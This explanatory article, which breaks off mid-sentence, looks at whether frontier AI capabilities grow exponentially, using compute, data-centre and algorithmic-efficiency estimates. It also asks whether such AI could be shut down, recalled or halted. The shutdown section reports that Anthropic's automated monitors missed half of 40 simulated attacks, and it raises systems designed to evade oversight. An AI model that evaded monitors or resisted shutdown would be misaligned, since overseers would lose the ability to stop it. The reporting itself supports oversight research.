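# How fast AI is improving, and whether frontier AI can be switched off

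## What do the two claims say?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In 2026, these are the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies. Two claims about frontier AI often appear together in public debate. The growth claim is that AI capabilities improve exponentially because the computing power and algorithms behind them do. The switch claim is that nobody could turn frontier AI off with a single switch, because many organisations develop it and many machines host it.

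People who work or have worked in government now make versions of both claims. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee a conclusion from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times) reports that the institute is "highly uncertain" but believes capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Paul Christiano is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In the opening summary of *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expects much faster gains within a year or two and argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds.

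Neither claim is precise enough to test as it stands. "Capabilities" could mean a dozen different measurements, and "off" has at least three meanings.

### From chips to users

Take an invented company with an invented model called Heron. All its numbers here are round ones, for illustration.

The company trains Heron for 100 days on 100,000 chips, each of which performs huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Heron starts as a long list of random numbers. The training software feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds reward good answers and finished tasks. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run uses about 3.5 × 10^26 floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and researchers use this unit to measure compute, the amount of calculation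 a job uses.

The weights are the model's numbers at the end of training. A trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a drive from an ordinary electronics shop. Someone with access to the file could therefore copy Heron over a cable in an afternoon, even though training it takes a building full of chips a few months.

To sell access, the company loads the file onto inference servers. Inference means running a finished model to get answers or actions, and one server needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory. Suppose the company runs a thousand servers in ten data centres, with a copy of Heron on each server. When a user types a question, the company's software sends it to a free copy.

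Many requests come from programs instead of people. Such a program, known as a harness, calls the model repeatedly, stores notes between calls and carries out the actions the model proposes. The model and harness together make an agent. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage, the script and the audience.

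The company can make the next Heron better by using more compute or by finding methods that reach the same performance with less, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The two gains multiply, so four times the compute, used with methods twice as efficient, gives eight times the effective compute.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time:

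x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Here x0 is the value at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis is marked 1, 2, 4, 8 at equal steps, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. AI researchers plot most of their trends this way because a bend is much easier to see in a straight line than in a curve.

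A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February, with newer models, in under five. Doubling every eight months gives a yearly factor of 2.8, and doubling every five months gives 5.3. Over two years, those rates give factors of 8 and 28. Because d is in the exponent, halving it squares the yearly factor, so small disagreements about d lead to large disagreements about where things will stand in three years. Conversely, a quantity that triples each year has a doubling time of 12/log2(3), or about 7.6 months.

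The definition of exponential growth doesn't require the growth to be fast or to last. Savings at 2% interest, for example, grow exponentially but take 35 years to double.

Growth could be linear, S-shaped or hyperbolic instead of exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first and then levels off below a ceiling. Hyperbolic growth eventually becomes faster than any exponential, since each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table, all four curves start at 1 and double in the first year.

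| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-shaped (ceiling of 20) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | no finite value |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6.6 | |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 10.2 | |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 13.8 | |

The hyperbolic column follows 2/(2 − t). It reaches 4 after a year and a half, 8 three months later, and infinity at year two, so no real quantity can follow it that long. On a logarithmic chart, the linear and S-shaped curves bend downward and the hyperbola upward.

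A good exponential fit to past data is weak evidence that growth won't level off, because an S-shaped curve can look almost the same early on. In year two, the S-shaped column is at 3.8 and the exponential column is at 4, a difference that noise would hide in almost any AI measurement. By year five, the S-shaped value is less than half the exponential one.

Gross world product may be a historical example of faster-than-exponential growth. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes its growth over human history as hyperbolic, and suggests this is partly because advances in technology tend to speed up further advances. The AI equivalent is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. The institute's drop from eight months to under five is consistent with the early part of a hyperbolic curve, but a single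 shortening isn't enough to distinguish that from a one-time step to a steeper exponential.

### Inputs and capabilities

According to the growth claim, AI capabilities are growing because compute and algorithms are improving exponentially. That explanation can be wrong even if both inputs do grow exponentially, because how much capabilities improve as inputs grow has to be measured.

Suppose Heron's effective compute doubles every six months, and its score on some exam rises by three points per doubling. The score then rises six points a year, so exponential growth in compute produces linear growth in the score. Now suppose that the length of task Heron can finish grows as the square root of effective compute. Task length then doubles every twelve months, which is still exponential growth, but at half the rate of compute. Both could be true of the same model in the same year. The exam score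 must eventually flatten however much compute grows, because it cannot exceed 100%.

Anyone who says that capabilities are growing exponentially therefore needs to name a measure. Many strong statements about speed don't. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes frontier models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". This compares progress with expectations, which linear growth can also exceed.

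The disagreement over self-improvement is largely about the same conversion rate. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability speeds up research by less, and any acceleration needs exponentially more compute and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, takes the other side. It examined an acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025, concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

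If METR is right, capabilities can improve faster even if compute growth doesn't speed up. That would weaken a version of the growth claim based only on compute. The fuller version might still hold, since AI help with research would presumably show up as faster algorithmic progress. But as Noahpinion points out, METR used unpublished Anthropic data and Anthropic's own capability index, so outsiders cannot check the guess.

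### Shutdown, recall and halt

A *shutdown* stops one model on the machines its developer or host controls. A *recall* stops every copy of a model, including copies held by other people. A *halt* stops all developers in all countries from developing frontier AI and, where needed, from deploying it. Much of the argument about kill switches comes from people using one word for all three.

The switch claim is mostly false for a shutdown. Heron's owner can order its software to stop passing on requests and to clear the weights from all thousand servers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September 2026 that most AI labs have ways to shut down their own systems (The Indian Express, 2026), though he thinks the law may need to require them. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *What even is an AI kill switch* (Hall, 2026) that a local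 cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that a global one is "an almost impossible thing to do".

The best-known statement of the switch claim, from the same month, is in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*: "There's no actual red button that can shut off AI." The article argues that strong systems have no single plug because they run across many computers. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that the data centres are spread around the world and have backup systems to keep workloads running through an outage. This is right about the physical setup but doesn't settle much about control, because a single decision can shut down ten data centres if one company's software controls them all.

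Axios's better point is that someone has to notice a problem before deciding to shut a system down, and even an easy shutdown can come too late. Nobody yet knows whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Anthropic tested its automated monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitors never caught 20 of the attacks, and only eight were caught every time. OpenAI now has staff on call who must pause a suspicious agent unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

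President Trump's reassurance is also about shutdown. Axios quotes him as saying that people will "always have something to stop them", and he went on to imagine "a little gear" for a robot he dislikes. That is reasonable enough for one robot with a known owner, but it doesn't apply to a model whose weights have been copied outside its developer's servers.

The switch claim becomes true once a model's file has left the company. If a thief copies Heron's one-terabyte file, or the company publishes it as an open-weight model, which anybody may download and run, the company can still delete the model from its own thousand servers, but every other copy keeps working. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. She was talking about AI in general, including AI on phones and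 laptops. Recalling one frontier model would be a smaller job, because a model of that size needs serious hardware, but the company would still have to find every copy. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the least risk-averse group, rather than the most cautious developer, decides whether a dangerous model becomes public, and if that group's judgement is wrong, the release may be impossible to reverse.

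Substitution is a separate problem. Nguyen points out that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch from one company's model to another's when a connection fails. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems too strong, because a harness does nothing without a model, and each company that hosts a model can refuse the harness access. But his example does show that all of these companies would have to refuse, and that someone would also have to find anyone running a private copy of an open-weight model.

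A halt is different because it targets everyone's next model as well as the current ones. The British government had this in mind when it rejected a proposed emergency power in September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026), adding that blocking models at home would not prevent other countries from developing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that a switch in one country would do little to protect that country, though he sees some hope in companies acting together.

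Clark says that labs can pull the plug on their own systems. In June he had told BBC Newsnight that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal, The Journal reported, and he used the same image on CNN, according to Quartz (2026). These claims are compatible, because pulling the plug means shutting a system down, while braking means halting development. According to The Indian Express, the venture capitalist David Sacks objects to the brake pedal claim on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI are themselves at the frontier, so they need nobody's permission to slow down. He is right that each company can slow itself down. Anthropic did so in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of its latest model, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

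But if Anthropic slowed its own AI development, that would not slow OpenAI or a laboratory in China. To slow them all, governments or companies would need an agreement and a way to check that the others were complying. The Journal reported that Anthropic has compared this task to nuclear arms control and judged it harder, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

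## Is the computing power behind AI growing exponentially?

The computing power behind AI is mostly growing exponentially, but the rate depends on what is being measured. "AI compute" can mean the largest training run, the largest cluster of chips or all the AI chips in the world, and people often quote the growth rate of one as if it were the rate for another.

The compute used in a training run is a total amount, measured in FLOP, and Heron's run used 3.5 × 10^26. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on one job, and its speed is measured in FLOP per second. The world's stock of compute is the combined speed of all AI chips in use. Because chips differ, researchers usually give speeds in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the leading chip of the 2023 AI boom, and a data centre with a million H100-equivalents has the peak speed of a million H100s.

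Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. The table's figures for training runs and chip sales are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The data-centre figure is from a June analysis by Epoch AI, and the supercomputer figure is from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues.

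| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs | 5× since 2020 | 5.2 months | Estimates for individual models |
| Speed of the largest data centre | 3.3× since August 2024 | 7 months | Satellite images, permits, company statements |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× from 2019 to 2025 | 9 months | A database of individual systems |
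| Speed of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | 9 months | Company accounts, analysts' reports |

Over three years, the fastest of these rates multiplies a quantity by 125 and the slowest by about 16.

### The largest training runs

Companies rarely publish the training compute of closed models, whose weights they keep private, so Epoch estimates it from public information. If Epoch knows the number of weights, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, D, it can estimate the compute, C, with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per weight per token.

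If Epoch AI knows more about the hardware, it can multiply the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. At Heron's useful speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, these ranges give a total between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Some estimates are based on much less evidence. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates from this that the training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It labels its figure for the larger Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

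Epoch AI estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute for models that were among the five largest when they came out. Its 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 4× to 6× a year. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, it finds a similar rate of 4.4× a year.

The choice of models affects the estimated growth rate. In an analysis of the longer history, Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go. Including them would make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch considered them unusual because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. That was a fair reason to exclude them, although a growing share of frontier models' training now also goes into attempts the models generate themselves.

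A calculation from only two models shows how much the end point matters. The yearly growth factor between them is:

(C2 / C1)^(1/t)

Here C1 and C2 are the earlier and later amounts of compute, and t is the number of years between them. Epoch puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. That is a 23-fold increase in 23 months, or 5.1× a year. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Ending the calculation there gives a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or only 4.0× a year. The rate is lower because the next record came early and was small, not because anything had gone wrong with AI development in those five months.

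In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Companies have presumably trained larger models without publishing enough for Epoch to estimate the computing power used, so growth was probably faster than the 25-fold in 40 months, or 2.6× a year, that we would get if Grok 4 were still the largest.

Errors in the estimates also matter. If Epoch's figure for Grok 3 were twice the true one, the growth rate from GPT-4 to Grok 3 would be 3.6× a year instead of 5.1×. A line fitted through dozens of models is much less sensitive to an error in one estimate, but it still ends at the last model whose compute outsiders can estimate.

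### Data centres and the world's chips

Data centres are harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power capacity from satellite images, permits and public statements, then works out how much computing the owner's usual chips could do with that power. By its estimates, the record for a single data centre rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in late May 2026. By November it had reached 1.5 million, at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

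The rate of 3.3× a year comes from a line fitted to only ten record-holders. Epoch expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and its opening dates within three months, about 80% of the time. When it randomly shifted the data within such margins and refitted the line 1,000 times, the rates ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. This overlaps the range for training runs, so the two could be growing at the same rate.

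The largest data centre isn't necessarily the largest cluster. Its owner may divide it among several jobs, or a developer may combine several clusters for one job. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster", according to the technical notes *GPT 4.5*.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers a longer period and looks at the clusters. According to a summary in the newsletter Superintelligence, *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, the leading systems became 2.5× faster each year, while the number of chips in them grew 1.6× a year. That implies each chip became about 1.6× faster a year. These are theoretical speeds, which according to the paper aren't always a good guide to how useful a system is for large training runs.

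Epoch AI infers worldwide chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. It covers the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of AI computing capacity. By the end of 2025, these companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s.

In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the sales had grown 3.3× a year since 2022. Its October figure was 2.5× a year since 2024. Much of the difference comes from the starting date, because the January figure includes 2023, when sales grew about 6×, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

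Both figures measure new sales, and total computing power can grow at a different rate from sales. The difference here is small because sales have grown so fast that most of the world's AI computing power is only a year or two old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6× in the latest year.

Growth in chip sales has therefore slowed from about 6× to 2.5× a year, which is a clear bend on a logarithmic chart. A single exponential fits the period since 2024 well enough, but not the whole period since 2022. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024. It isn't statistically significant, and buyers may just have been between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. A week after the October estimate, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, had doubled its shipments of Google's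 chips in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything the five companies had sold by the end of 2025.

### Money, cheaper chips and longer runs

A developer can put more compute into a training run by spending more or by getting more compute per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training grows 3.5× a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year. Multiplying these gives 5.2×, close to the measured growth of 5×. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up to the total, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest.

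Part of the extra spending buys time. Since 2020, according to Epoch AI, the largest runs have become 1.4× longer each year. That leaves growth of 2.5× a year in spending per day of training, which makes the full breakdown:

2.5 (spending per day) × 1.4 (length of run) × 1.49 (performance per dollar) ≈ 5.2

In logarithms again, the shares are roughly 55%, 20% and 25%. They are only approximate, since Epoch measured the three rates over different periods.

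Epoch AI earlier broke the growth down by hardware instead of dollars. From 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69× a year, the length of the run 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. The number of chips contributed about 40% of the growth, or 48% counting only the five largest models at any time. Both methods therefore suggest that bigger hardware purchases are the main cause. Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years, because beyond about nine months a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

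Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the figure of 1.49× a year is an average over both periods.

Most of the money comes from a few very large companies. Early in 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF expected the 14 largest listed data-centre operators to make nearly $750 billion in capital investments that year, up from just under $450 billion in 2025, which is growth of about 1.67×. Multiplying this by the 1.49× gain in performance per dollar gives 2.5×, the same as the growth in chip sales. The match is partly luck, because the investments also include land, buildings and ordinary servers. Still, it suggests that higher spending and better chips are enough to explain the growth in the world's computing power.

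This spending has accelerated. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) put the capital spending of the biggest cloud and internet companies at $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That was almost 180% more than three years earlier, an average growth of about 1.4× a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported capital spending of about $52.5 billion in 2024. In July 2026, it raised its plan for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), which would be nearly four times its 2024 spending.

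Frontier developers are increasing their compute budgets faster still. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These companies' compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. This can't continue indefinitely, and the money is limited too. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five of the largest companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

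### GPT-5 and the shift to reinforcement learning

New frontier models don't necessarily need exponentially more training compute than their predecessors. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet it performed better on many useful tasks. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP.

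OpenAI had changed how it divided training between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which comes later and rewards good answers. Post-training increasingly consists of reinforcement learning, in which software checks the model's attempts at mathematics problems or programming tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of post-training. This led to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

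Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training spending to $20 million and get the same result. Epoch calls the tenfold estimate rough because the data were limited and the effect varied by benchmark.

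OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model. Epoch argues that this would have taken too many experiments and too much new training data while OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

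The saving also depended on post-training using little compute, which would not last. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 10% after four months and match pre-training after eight. Expanding post-training further would then noticeably increase the compute used by the whole run. Epoch therefore expected total compute to start growing quickly again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

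GPT-5 was the clearest case of a wider pattern. Epoch notes that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which works out at growth of under 1.6× a year. The 5× trend describes the largest models, which weren't always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, didn't clearly beat its rivals. Those years don't fit well with the simple version of the growth claim, that capabilities rise because each frontier model gets exponentially more training compute.

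GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI's estimates count only the final run, but it reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes both experiments and final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

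Inference has also become more important. A reasoning model can often give a better answer if it works for longer, so developers can improve results by using more compute on each question as well as on training. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of inference, because the model has to produce every attempt before the software can check it. Chips and software have become much better at inference. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year when its raw compute capacity grew 2.6×.

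### The closed models of 2026

No public estimate in FLOP appears to exist for any closed model released in 2026. According to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so the 6ND method can't be used. But in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls Astra "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip, and the ones used for Astra were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

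A rough calculation gives a range for Astra's training compute. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 H100s. If OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 B200s at Heron's level of efficiency, for as long as it trained GPT-4.5, the run took between 8 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Compared with GPT-4, that would be growth of roughly 3× a year over three and a half years. If OpenAI also doubled each chip's useful speed by using lower-precision arithmetic, the rate would be about 3.5× to 4× a year.

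If those numbers are right, GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch forecast, and OpenAI's training compute has grown more slowly than the 5× trend since GPT-4, though still clearly exponentially. But the length of the run is a guess, the GPU count is given only as "more than 100,000", and another company may have trained a model with more compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. A run that used all of them for the same length of time, at the same speed per chip, would use about four times as much compute.

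## How much do better algorithms add?

Better algorithms probably cut the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance severalfold each year, but the exact rate is poorly known. Central estimates range from about 2× to 60× a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have used the same name for different quantities.

"Algorithms" here loosely means the model's structure and training method, and usually also the choice and cleaning of the training text.

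Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute newer algorithms need to reach the same performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as the baseline. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that they re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

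As a formula, effective compute is:

E = C · A

C is physical compute, and A is the gain in efficiency since some chosen date, when A was 1.

The growth rates multiply too. Compute in the largest training runs grows about 5× a year. If algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year and doubles every three months. If they improve 10× a year, it grows 50× and doubles in just over two months. Over three years, effective compute grows about 3,400× at the low rate and 125,000× at the high rate. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 40% of the growth at the low rate and 60% at the high rate.

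### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It begins with a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as the model and its training text grow:

L = L0 + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the error, N and D are again the numbers of weights and tokens, and L0 is the error that no model could avoid. The other letters are constants. Ho's team treated each newer model as if it had more weights and more text than it did, by factors that grow exponentially with its release date. They then found the growth rates that best matched the published errors. By this estimate, the compute requirement halved about every eight months, or fell nearly 3× a year, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period.

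The team assumed exponential growth at the outset, so a good fit doesn't show that progress was exponential. They also assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any one date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. One of the 2024 paper's authors calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay that gives only its author's views.

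The next estimate uses capability scores instead of prediction errors. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score for each of 179 models. They assumed that the score, S, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = k ln C + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but not in method. They had enough data for only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of:

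e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Much of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating it from Llama 2 alone gives about 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. On their central estimate, better methods alone would have raised the frontier score by about 0.3 points a year with no growth in compute. The score actually rose by 0.55 points a year, so algorithms would account for a little over half of the rise.

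The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median slope was a 16× fall per year in the compute needed to reach a given score. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement was nearly 60×, which means the compute needed halves about every two months.

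These lines are fragile. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, each line has at most eight models on it, and the slopes for single thresholds range from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest line starts at Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with far less, but algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. Removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1-405B, lowers the weighted average to 44× a year but leaves the median at 16×.

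One critic in the comments called the method unreliable, but then forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall about 13-fold in the following year. That is not very far from Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

| Estimate | Method | Rate per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Scaling law with exponential progress, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval, recalculated later with updated data) |
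| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores against compute | 6× | 1× to 50× across three model families |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60×; best guess 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI essay | Author's judgement, counting post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

All four ranges include every rate between 2× and 50×, so the estimates disagree less than their headline numbers do. But they also do little to narrow down the rate.

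### Catching up is easier than leading

Scher measured how fast the cost of catching up falls after someone first reaches a given level of capability. Effective compute is meant to describe progress at the frontier, which is harder to observe. To know how much better today's methods are than those of 2012, we would need to see what a 2012 developer could have done with a modern budget. Nobody had such a budget then, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

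Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know the goal is possible, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's output. Catch-up progress matters for how widely a capability spreads. It also matters for compute caps, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware. But it is the wrong number for the growth claim, because multiplying Scher's 60× by the 5× growth in the largest training runs would combine the followers' progress with the leaders' budgets.

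The difference is especially large with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model called BERT with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. A developer who can use an existing larger model does save that compute, but someone has to train the larger model first. Ho and colleagues left out the models they knew were distilled, while Scher kept them in. Developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation, so neither approach can fully separate its effect from other improvements.

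Better data probably explain a lot of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have to be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and the Epoch AI essay points out that the two designs don't look different enough for that. The essay takes up the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of the improvement has come from data. Developers used to train on messy web pages, but now they filter their text heavily, generate synthetic text for the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data. The essay's author isn't sure that better data are enough to explain the gains, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

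The estimate also depends on the choice of test. Even early methods can pass an easy test with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. The same methods might have needed an impractical amount of compute to pass a hard test, which can make algorithms seem responsible for almost all the progress. Newer benchmarks also test skills that hardly anyone was trying to teach models in 2023, such as using software tools. And developers can train for well-known benchmarks in ways that raise scores more than usefulness.

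Some of the training compute that better algorithms save can also move to inference, as happened with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which is a reduction of about 40× a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, and it writes so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to run.

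### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, then undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

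They also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced after 2017. All the tested changes together gave a gain of 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying their separate gains, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100×.

The missing gains depended on network size. When the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, the gap between them widened as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But the smaller improvements made to Transformers since 2017 helped about equally at every size they tested.

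They then extrapolated to a typical large budget of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP:

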